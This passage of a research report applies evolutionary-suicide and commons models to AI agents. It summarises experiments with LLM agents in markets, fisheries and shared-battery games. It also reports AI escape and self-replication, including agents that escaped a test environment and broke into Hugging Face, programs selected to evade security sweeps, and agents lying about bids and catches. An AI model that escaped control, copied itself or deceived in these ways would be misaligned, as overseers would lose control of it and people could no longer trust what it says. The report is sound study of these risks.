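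In such a community, a resistant strain that grows faster displaces more toxin producers, which can allow the sensitive strain to increase and displace the resistant strain. The researchers let the resistant strain evolve in arrays of 96 wells, diluting the cultures into fresh medium every 12 hours. It evolved the weakest competitive ability when migration was local and all three strains were present. It became more competitive when migrants could go anywhere, and also when it lived alone with local migration. Local migration therefore produced restraint only when faster growth later harmed the strain.

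A simulation supported this explanation. Faster growth evolved again when the researchers shuffled the wells that contained only resistant cells and changed nothing else. The shuffling separated fast growers from the damage they had caused.

Local movement can even favour faster killing. Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017), in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, used a phage of *Pseudomonas* bacteria with fast strains that killed a host in about 29 minutes and slow strains that took about 37. The slow strains spread better to new hosts, but the fast strains outcompeted them when several phages infected the same cell. Over about 20 phage generations, the experiment varied how related the phages in each well were and how scarce hosts became.

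When hosts were scarcest, fast-killing phages won regardless of relatedness. Slower killing evolved only when hosts were more plentiful and relatedness was high. Leggett and colleagues interpret fast killing as another way of using hosts prudently, because fast-killing strains spread less. But the fast-killing strains already spread poorly when the experiment began, so it could not produce a phage that both killed and spread slowly. The experiment shows that a population may limit its spread without becoming less harmful to each host.

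Lion and Boots (2010), in *Are parasites “prudent” in space?*, found that in simple mathematical models without immunity, local infection favours restraint in parasites only if births and deaths keep replacing hosts. In diseases with little host turnover, including many human diseases, they expect restraint mainly in parasites that leave survivors with long-lasting immunity. Local infection alone is therefore not enough to predict how harmful a parasite will become.

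### Lineages that exhaust their surroundings

Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2015), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, applied the same reasoning to an extreme form of restraint, dying early. Their model is a grid in which each site is empty, contains a resource, or contains a resource and a consumer. In each time step:

- A resource without a consumer spreads into each neighbouring empty site with probability g.
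- A consumer reproduces into each neighbouring site that has only a resource, with probability p.
- A consumer exhausts the resource at its own site with probability v, leaving the site empty.
- A consumer dies of internal causes with probability q, leaving the resource behind.

Both p and q can evolve. For every combination of g and v that Werfel and colleagues tested, q stayed above zero, even though selection would seem to favor consumers with q at zero, which never die of internal causes. The average lifespan that evolved ranged from about 3 time steps to 170.

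Longer-lived mutants had more descendants at first, sometimes for hundreds of generations. But they also depleted the resource around them, and their distant descendants inherited the impoverished area. Shorter-lived lineages with richer surroundings replaced them. A test that followed a mutant for only a few generations would have wrongly indicated that selection favored longer life.

The researchers also introduced single invaders into established populations. With g at 0.1 and v at 0.05, an invader whose descendants could evolve internal death took over a population without it in about 2.5% of trials. An invader without internal death did so in only about 0.002%. In several million trials across all the settings, no invader without internal death displaced a population that had it.

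The model also produces something close to the self-caused extinction described in earlier sections. When the resource regrew most slowly (g = 0.005), populations with internal death survived, but those without it failed to persist at any tested value of v.

Werfel and colleagues argue that selection can favour a gene that kills its owner without bringing that owner any benefit. They say the conventional objection to this averages over a whole population and so ignores differences between rich and poor areas. Their reply is sound within the model, but the mechanism still depends on kinship, because the consumers that benefit from an early death are neighbours, and neighbours are usually relatives when reproduction is short-range.

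A stronger objection is that many real animals can leave the areas they deplete. In the simulations, self-limited lifespans did not evolve when consumers could disperse over distances that were large compared with the grid, because overexploiters could move on to new areas. Lion and Boots's result is another reason for caution, because it shows that the effect of local interaction depends on the details of births, deaths and immunity. Werfel and colleagues did test many variants, including sexual reproduction and gradual depletion, and restraint evolved in nearly all of them. The result is therefore robust for this family of models, but it does not establish how often real species meet the models' conditions.

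The link to real ageing is also indirect. Werfel and colleagues cite animals such as salmon, which die after reproducing once. But natural selection can also favour a trait that increases early reproduction and happens to shorten life. The model predicts less death from internal causes where predators or accidents kill many individuals, because these deaths also spare the resource. Werfel and colleagues present their mechanism as an addition to the standard explanations of ageing.

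### Selection between species

A population with none of these restraints may die out before biologists can study it, so the species alive today are a filtered sample. Haldane suggested in 1939 that a species could become so efficient that it destroyed its food and starved. The writer Helena Cronin later dismissed the idea as a concession to socialist ideology, but Rankin and colleagues argue in their paper on species-level selection that Haldane was right.

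Their model has two species that compete for overlapping resources. Members of species 1 can evolve to fight one another, while members of species 2 never fight. When the incentive to compete (a) is 0.1 and the personal cost (c) is 1, the stable effort is 0.09, as calculated earlier. Fighting reduces the density of species 1 by only about 9% if it lives alone, but if species 2 is present, species 1 goes extinct before its effort reaches 0.09. If the incentive is halved to 0.05, both species survive, but species 1 becomes much rarer.

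A trait that would cause only mild evolutionary deterioration in an isolated population can therefore drive that population extinct when a competitor is present. The model may understate this danger, because in it species 2 gets none of the resources that species 1 wastes.

Rankin and colleagues then simulated many species that could split into new ones. Each species had its own incentive to compete, which new species largely inherited, and it died out if its evolved level of fighting reduced its density too far. The median incentive started at 3.46. Among the survivors, the median was 1.65 when species evolved in isolation and 0.63 when they competed in a community. These values are for very wasteful fighting, but the pattern was similar when fighting was less wasteful.

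In the simulation, individuals in every species compete as hard as it benefits them to, even when their species is in danger. This differs from the older idea that individuals hold back for the good of their species, which biologists largely abandoned after the debates of the 1960s. Species in which fighting brings large individual benefits die out more often, so a larger share of the remaining species are ones in which it does not. Selection between species can change which species exist, but it cannot stop a harmful mutant from spreading within one of them.

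Selection between species may preserve genetic arrangements that make cheating difficult. When the amoeba *Dictyostelium* runs short of food, some cells die to form a stalk that holds up the others as spores. The gene *dimA* affects both stalk and spore formation, so a *dimA* mutant that avoids becoming stalk also has trouble making spores. Cheaters are less likely to take over a species with such a link. But the link could have arisen for unrelated reasons, so its existence does not prove that selection between species produced it.

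Self-destruction can be much more common than it appears from living species alone. Suppose that one in ten new species is prone to self-destruction and lasts 10,000 years on average, while the others last a million. If new species form at a steady rate, only about one living species in 900 will be short-lived, but self-destruction will account for one extinction in ten.

Living species may lack fatal levels of conflict simply because the incentives to compete are rarely strong enough to endanger them. To distinguish this explanation from selection between species, Rankin and colleagues suggest studying species that people have introduced to new areas. If selection between species matters, introduced species with strong internal conflict should fail more often against unfamiliar competitors. Extreme conflict should also be rarer in communities with many species.

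### How common self-caused extinction is

To attribute an extinction to selection, a biologist has to show that the population would have survived in the same surroundings if the trait had not spread. In a laboratory, researchers can keep samples of the ancestral type and test whether it survives the conditions that its descendants did not. They can also test whether the new type increases when it is rare. If it doesn't, it may have spread by chance. In the wild, the surroundings usually change at the same time as the trait, and researchers can't repeat the population's history without the trait.

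Both causes will often be involved. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model, consumers with a harvesting intensity of 1 can survive a gradual fall of nearly 18% in the resource's maximum birth rate. If they have evolved to an intensity of 4, a fall of about 2.5% is enough to wipe out both them and the resource. Field researchers might record a slightly drier climate followed by an extinction and correctly conclude that the dry weather triggered it, but they would miss the evolution that had made such a small change fatal.

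Fossils rarely preserve the necessary evidence. Hard parts can show that a trait changed, but not whether the change gave its bearers an advantage over their neighbours. The last steps before a fold can also be tiny. In the harvesting example, the final mutant harvests only half a percent more intensely than the residents. If a consumer lives for about a year, that mutant takes roughly 1,000 years to increase from a thousandth of the population to the level that causes the collapse. A single fossil bed can mix remains from a period that long.

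Rankin and colleagues mention that competition for mates may have contributed to the extinction of the Irish elk, a deer with enormous antlers, but call this "far from certain". The size of the antlers shows how much males invested in them, but not whether the species would have survived with smaller ones.

Comparisons between many species are more informative. Besides the ostracods described in the previous section, Rankin and colleagues cite studies that link extinction risk to more intense sperm competition in birds and to larger plant genomes, which tend to contain more selfish DNA. These patterns would be expected if internal conflict endangers species, but they are still correlations. Genome size, for example, may affect a plant's growth in ways unrelated to selfish DNA.

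Reviewers have not estimated how often evolutionary suicide occurs. In 2007, Rankin and colleagues called this perhaps the most challenging open question, partly because a population that destroys itself also removes the evidence. In 2013, Parvinen and Dieckmann listed known examples, citing more than a dozen theoretical works but only one experiment, Fiegna and Velicer's on *Myxococcus*. The flies that ran out of males are another strong laboratory case. Evolutionary deterioration is probably common, because it requires only that individuals benefit from something that harms the group more. Extinction by selection alone is probably much rarer, but selection may often have weakened species that something else then drove extinct.

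## Whether AI agents undergo natural selection

Nothing in these models requires the competitors to be alive. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three requirements for natural selection in 1970, and none of them mentions genes. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, discuss how they apply to AI systems:

- Individuals differ in some trait.
- The differences affect how many offspring or copies each individual leaves.
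- Offspring or copies resemble the individuals they came from.

LLM agents are large language models set up to take repeated actions towards a goal. Whether they meet these requirements depends on how people use them. A thousand identical copies of one agent have no variation. If the agents differ but nobody copies one more than another, there is no selection. If each agent improves with practice, the population changes through learning rather than selection. Selection, unlike learning, can change a population even if no agent changes during its lifetime, by changing which agents are in it.

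### What agents could inherit

An agent has several parts that people or other agents can copy separately.

| What passes to the copy | How copies come to differ | Why some versions become common |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | Developers train copies further on different data | Companies and users run some models more than others |
| Prompts (standing instructions in plain language) | People or models reword them | Operators reuse the prompts of agents that do well |
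| Tools and program code | People or models edit them | Operators keep the versions that pass tests |
| Behaviour | Agents imitate one another imperfectly | Agents imitate some behaviour more readily |

These parts can have different histories, because an operator can give a new model an old model's prompt. A part can also spread even when it harms the whole, as selfish genes do. For example, a prompt that people like to share could become common even if agents work worse with it.

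Meeting Lewontin's requirements means only that some versions displace others. Selection harms the population, as in the earlier sections, only if individuals also gain at one another's expense and their gains reduce something they all depend on.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's requirements for natural selection. He compared AI agents to living things, with many acting in the world at once, whereas many earlier warnings concerned a single system in one laboratory pursuing its objective to an extreme. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of his argument, natural selection usually favours selfishness, and the conditions that favour altruism, such as kinship or reciprocity, are unlikely to hold for AIs far more capable than people.

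Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the three requirements, but they point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so selection favoured meekness and obedience. By the usual definition, a population is under domestication while humans control its reproduction and goes feral when it escapes that control. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since breeders have also selected some dogs for viciousness and armed forces could select AI systems for lethality.

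Human control also does not prevent the wasteful escalation described earlier. A company that keeps whichever trading agent wins the most from its rivals selects for a high z/Z in Frank's model, just as natural selection does. To favour the group's output, the company would have to compare whole groups of agents.

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small, confined example of the ecosystem scenario. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*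 that such systems have produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

Müller and colleagues think that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and uses a language model to write a new version of it. Boudry objects that performance on two sets of programming problems largely determines which agents have offspring, and that humans chose those problems. They have the same disagreement about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and colleagues compare the many users who copy and alter these models to an ecology, while Boudry compares the users to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without any central plan.

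A deeper disagreement is over whether selecting AI systems for capability makes them harder to control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. That example is weak, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while an agent that writes code and uses a network already has skills it would need to escape. But having those skills does not mean an agent will tend to escape, and only measurements on real agents could show whether selecting for skill increases that tendency.

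### Control that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control of reproduction selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This could mislead the people in charge, because the total population can shrink at first while a resistant variant spreads. Suppose that 1,000 self-copying programs multiply 50-fold between security sweeps, and that each sweep deletes 99% of them. Each program then leaves half a survivor on average, so the population halves with every sweep. But if one of the programs is a variant that sweeps delete only 90% of the time, it leaves five survivors on average. After three sweeps, the total has fallen to about 250, and the variant makes up half of it. After the fourth, the total is almost 700 and rising.

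Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race that neither side wins. He points out that computer viruses have never caused a true catastrophe and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Both comparisons are less reassuring than they seem. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses have no source of mutations, so the arms race with antivirus software has mostly been between two groups of programmers. Parasites that exterminated their only host disappeared with it, so biologists are left with the filtered sample described in the previous section.

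Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would escape a test of 1,000 trials 99% of the time. Boudry then pointed out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. But a rare fault in one dog harms few people, while a fault in a model is present in every copy.

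The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Müller and colleagues concede that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem possible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cited the incident as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The incident does show that developers do not always control their agents, but it would count as feral evolution only if the escaped agents had also left varying descendants, some of which left more copies than others.

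Finally, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against irreversible damage. Boudry answers that precaution has often done harm, for example when fear of nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. The two sides differ less in practice than this suggests, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. They disagree mainly about how close AI is to evolving without human control.

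Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system around it. Based on Lewontin's requirements for natural selection, regulators could measure how much an agent's copies differ, how reliably those differences are passed on, and how strongly they affect the number of further copies. Regulators would also need to record who can stop the copying.

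Much of this dispute is about whether AIs would become selfish. In a 2026 paper titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argue that the danger has a different source. The models in this report are consistent with that view, because selection in them requires no motives. The consumers in Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model destroy their resource simply because those that harvest more leave more offspring. An AI population could likewise evolve harmful traits even if no agent in it sought power or represented its own survival as a goal.

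### Twenty agents in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection among agents that could not have been deliberately selfish. In each run, 20 agents spent 25 rounds answering arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using a prompt that a language model had reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model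 that reworded the prompts was given the payment rule. The agents received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not learn from one round to the next.

To avoid losing money, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market. At the start, the average agent got 37% right and used about 310 tokens. It therefore lost about 210 units per round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds.

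The researchers also ran a neutral control with no payments. Two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. This kept variation and inheritance but removed selection. The results are averages over ten runs per condition:

| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
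| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Charging for tokens sharply reduced the accuracy of the answers, although the market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often (correlation 0.82), because writing out the steps helps a language model calculate. Prompts in the token market evolved phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to double-check the work.

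Accuracy rose in the neutral control, and although the rise was not statistically significant, it suggests that rewording alone may make prompts more careful. Rewording may therefore explain some of the improvement in the accuracy market. That market's final accuracy was still significantly higher than the control's, but its token use was not. The collapse in the token market is the clearer result, because selection lowered accuracy there even though rewording, if anything, raised it.

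The family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the token market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the control. The market replaced 1.99 agents per round and the control replaced 2, so the difference came from which prompts the market copied, not from turnover.

By Boudry and Friederich's definition, these agents were domesticated, because the researchers wrote the market's rules. But nobody had selected for wrong answers. A breeder who controls reproduction completely can still get an unwanted trait if it comes with a wanted one. Customers who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying, so Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where people cannot or do not verify an agent's work.

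The experiment is good evidence that selection can act on prompts, at least with one model and one kind of task. It is not a tragedy of the commons, because the agents shared no resource that could run out. The market paid 100 for every answer however bad the answers became, so one agent's work did not reduce another's income. The agents competed only for a place among the five potential parents. The population could not shrink, because a new agent replaced every bankrupt one. A closer test of the earlier models would pay the agents from a common fund that shrank as wrong answers drove customers away, and would replace bankrupt agents only while the fund could support them.

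An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) also combined inheritance with selection. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, agents played a donation game, and the top half survived each generation and gave advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral control, so these trends could have come from how newcomers rewrote the advice rather than from selection. The opposite results for the two models also mean that selection rules alone do not predict what evolves.

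### Language models that reproduce

In the market experiment, the experimenters' program did the copying. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether a language model can reproduce itself and evolve. Copying its weights file, the simplest method, is not enough for evolution because the copies are identical. This weakens the inference from self-copying to evolution in Müller and colleagues' reply. But an agent could copy its weights exactly and still change its prompt, and the market experiment shows that differences in prompts are enough for selection, so the concern remains.

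Hintze's main method uses a "genome", a string of program code that a model writes out. Running this code trains a new model to write the same string, and that model can then reproduce. Any mistake in writing the string is a mutation. The first genome was 1,791 characters long and produced a model with about 1.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Hintze followed a single line of descent for three generations, with 20 offspring in each. Between 14 and 15 of the offspring were exact copies, and all the others had fatal mutations. One saved the new model under a name the system did not recognise. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, to the code, a mutation that changed "ever" to "evs." survived. All 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them.

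In larger experiments, selection improved these small models, so they show both inheritance and selection. Selection also reduced their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its rate to zero. Without mutations, evolution would stop. That would not necessarily be safe, since the population could be left with a harmful trait as easily as a harmless one.

Five of nine leading models that Hintze asked could write a genome whose offspring also reproduced. Reproducing a large model in this way is much harder, because the parent has to pass on everything it has learned by training its offspring. Even with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, this training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring acquired only part of what the parent had learned. Hintze concludes that this route is infeasible for large models for now.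 A model could instead copy its weights and then train the copy on a collection of texts that also passes from parent to offspring, with changes. This would take less computing, but Hintze did not test it.

### Deception, approval and cheating

Other experiments use the language of evolution for changes that are closer to learning. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Another language model played the client and chose the winner from what the bidders said, without seeing their true abilities. An auditing model that could see those abilities counted the false claims. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

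When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models initially won 2% to 10% of contracts. After one revision, they won 20% to 48%, and the share of their turns that contained a false claim rose in every model. But from the start, the models had made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so competition mainly made existing deception more effective.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues does not establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. They did not test whether rare mutants could invade a population of deceivers. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and winners left no more copies than losers. The comparison with honesty is also unclear. Agents told to favour honesty could also win, with Gemini winning every contract, but some of these agents made more false claims per session than agents with no such guidance.

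The experiment would involve selection if operators copied the winners' instructions into new agents. Boudry argues that a language model's deception differs from an animal's because it has no effect on the model's future copies. In a market where operators reuse whatever wins contracts, deception would affect which agents are copied.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, harmful behaviour also increased. As in the token market, pressure on one trait changed another, but here training changed the models directly, so this too is learning. Selection would occur if developers started the next round from the most popular model and discarded the rest.

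Behaviour such as cheating could also spread without any training, if agents copy what they see their teammates do. This would be social learning rather than natural selection, since no agent need leave more copies than another, but the behaviour would still spread much as an infection does. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection becomes less effective when traits pass between lineages. That is right for traits that spread by making their carriers more successful, but a trait that spreads by contact does not have to help its carriers. Removing agents that cheat would therefore work only if operators caught them before other agents saw them cheat. If a quarter of the agents that see a cheat take up the habit, a cheater needs only five neighbours to pass it on to more than one of them on average.

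## What happens when AI agents compete for a shared resource

The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shared no resource that could run out. Other researchers have given LLM agents a lake, a battery or a service with limited capacity, and recorded whether it lasted. In most of these experiments, the agents inherit nothing and none leaves more copies than another. Those experiments therefore test only half of the biological argument, which is whether agents that gain by taking more will ruin the resource they all depend on.

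### Fishing from a shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, the game on which most later work builds. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons are left, they do not recover. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

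The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Beyond that, each extra ton an agent takes leaves two fewer tons the next month. If the agents share the catch equally, the agent that took the extra ton bears only 0.4 of a ton of that loss, so it gains from overfishing in the short run. Over a whole run, each agent catches about 120 tons if the group stays within the limit, but only 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month. Seven of the 13 models in the main results averaged between 20 and 21 tons. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs.

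The agents took too much partly because they did not foresee the effect of everyone's overfishing. Survival improved significantly when the prompt warned that if everyone takes more than the sustainable amount, the resource will decrease next month (wording given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. But when Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to an established group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53% to 33%.

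### Newer models in changed games

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) offers the closest comparison for newer ones. It tests eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a similar fishery where each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. In the easiest version, five agents need 35 units and the lake can supply 50. At least one agent survived to the end in 72.5% of the 40 runs, but all five survived in only 52.5%. The newer models did better than most of the older ones, but they still often failed when there was enough fish for everyone.

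In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew money from a pool that doubled after each round, up to a limit. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run. Better models cannot fully explain the improvement over GovSim, because one of the five was GPT-4o, which had failed in almost half of its GovSim runs.

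The payoffs probably matter more. Borah's agents also earn from whatever stays in the pool. Once the group is at the sustainable limit, taking another $3 raises an agent's payoff by 0.25 in that round but lowers it by 1.5 in the next, if nobody changes their behaviour. So even a selfish agent does best to hold back until the last round.

Borah next made one agent a "king" that chose last and could take everything the others had left. Four of the six models now lost the pool in every run, including GPT-5, which had never lost it when the agents had equal power. Across all 11 models tested, the pool collapsed sooner the more the dominant agent took (correlation −0.86). In a separate quiz, the six models chose sustainable use over an immediate grab at least 92% of the time, so the failures did not come from an inability to work out the better strategy.

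An unpredictable resource is harder to manage. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, multiplied the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3 each round. Groups of eight truthful GPT-4o agents without a leader never lasted all six rounds, while 63% of groups with elected leaders did. However, only the candidates had instructions about how much to value the group's reward. A permanent leader with group-minded instructions sustained the resource in 90% of runs, while one with competitive instructions never did. The leaders' instructions may therefore explain as much of the improvement as the elections do.

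Agents can also coordinate without talking. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and varied the prompt's instructions for how agents should reason. The group's total harvest was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others, and 400 when each worked out how to divide the resource using its own public role and what all of them could see. Prediction works badly among copies of one model because they make the same forecast and react to it in the same way.

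Announcements are a weaker basis for coordination. In a three-agent fishing game described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of 0 fish but took 5. The lie did no damage that time, because the other two agents had caught none and the lake could sustain a catch of 9. If the other two had reasoned the same way, the total catch would have been 15, which is 6 more than the lake could sustain.

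### Rules that agents write themselves

Rehm also let the agents make binding laws. After each harvest, an agent could propose a short computer program that capped catches, fined members, moved savings between them or expelled someone. A checker tested each proposal, the group voted, and any law that passed ran automatically in every later round.

With a plentiful lake, laws raised the share of runs that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons, so it is only suggestive. When the lake's capacity shrank, the benefit disappeared. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units per round, enough for four agents but not five. No group avoided starvation without laws, and 2.5% did with them.

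When some agents starved, the others were rarely saved, although thinning a population eases competition in some biological models. On average, fewer than one of the five agents survived to the end. An agent drops out only when its catch and savings can no longer sustain it, and by then the lake may be too depleted for the others.

Expelling one member early would have brought demand down to what the lake could supply. The agents proposed this but seldom approved it. Across the three versions of the game, about 17% of the 2,171 proposals were expulsions whose preview named the member who would be expelled, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then put one expulsion law to repeated test votes. It won 8% of individual votes when the preview named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come only in a future crisis.

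Two changes each raised success in the harshest version to 27.5%. One let the models reason at greater length, and every group that succeeded under this change reduced its membership. The other gave the group a starting treasury of 100 units. Because the final shortfall is seven units per round, the treasury could feed a fifth agent for all 12 rounds if the group voted to share it out. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all five members.

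### A shared battery

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of when agents overuse a resource, in this case stored energy. In the experiment, four copies of one model each manage a household with solar panels. By day, each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy, which it can store in its own battery or put into a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh. It can switch off some appliances, use its battery and request the rest from the reserve. The power grid supplies any remaining shortfall.

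Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know when it would end.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. It refills by the amount rS(1 − S/60) per round, where S is the energy it contains and r is its renewal rate. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, as for a fish stock that grows slowly when it is either sparse or crowded. The four households together need 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers kept this demand fixed and changed r, so that peak renewal was above, equal to or below 11. The last three columns give the reserve's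 average shortfall below its half-full level, over ten runs per model:

| Peak renewal (kWh per round) | Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 | 1.1 | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 | 1.2 | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The change at a ratio of 1 is a fold bifurcation of the kind described in earlier sections. Call the ratio ρ, and suppose that the households withdraw exactly 11 kWh every night. Renewal and withdrawals then balance at

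S = 30 × (1 ± √(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.8, the reserve has a stable level of 43.4 kWh and a threshold of 16.6 kWh, below which it runs down. The two levels meet at 30 kWh when ρ = 1, and no steady state exists at higher ρ. This meeting point, called a fold, required an Allee effect in Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model. Here fixed demand is enough, because users who never reduce their withdrawals take a growing fraction of a shrinking stock. But the researchers moved the system past the fold by slowing renewal, whereas in evolutionary suicide the spread of a trait within the population moves it past the fold.

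At ρ = 1.2, average reserves fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7. Of the 30 reserves, 29 were practically empty at some point during the runs. This first happened, on average, in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. Withdrawing 11 kWh every night would have emptied the reserve in about ten rounds, so the agents' choices delayed depletion but did not prevent it. More than 93% of the energy that households had to take from the grid came in the second half of the runs. That figure excludes appliances the agents had switched off, so it understates the loss of service.

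Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the depletion was avoidable. The best common policy for a planner who counts all four households' present and future service kept the reserve at least half full in every condition. The sacrifice would have been small, since demand at full capacity exceeded peak renewal by 1.83 kWh per round, or about 0.46 kWh per household, less than 5% of a household's needs for the night.

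The planner considers everyone's interests, so a second calculation modeled purely self-interested households. They also preserved the reserve when they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90%, they depleted it about as badly as the language models had. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the failure. Too little weight on the future would explain it, as would a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The calculations also covered only simple policies that do not change as the reserve falls.

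The agents depleted the resource again when the researchers restored fast renewal and raised demand to keep ρ at 1.2, so slow recovery was not the cause. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's.

### Limited room instead of a depleted stock

Some shared resources, such as a set of charging points, can be overloaded but not used up. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents built on very small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. The resource has room for between one and six agents, and the agents are not told how many. If too many try, they overload the system.

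Each model forecasts the next round's demand from recent figures. An agent's disposition determines whether it acts on this forecast or does the opposite. In the more sophisticated versions, dispositions change with experience, and in the most sophisticated one, agents also group with others of similar disposition.

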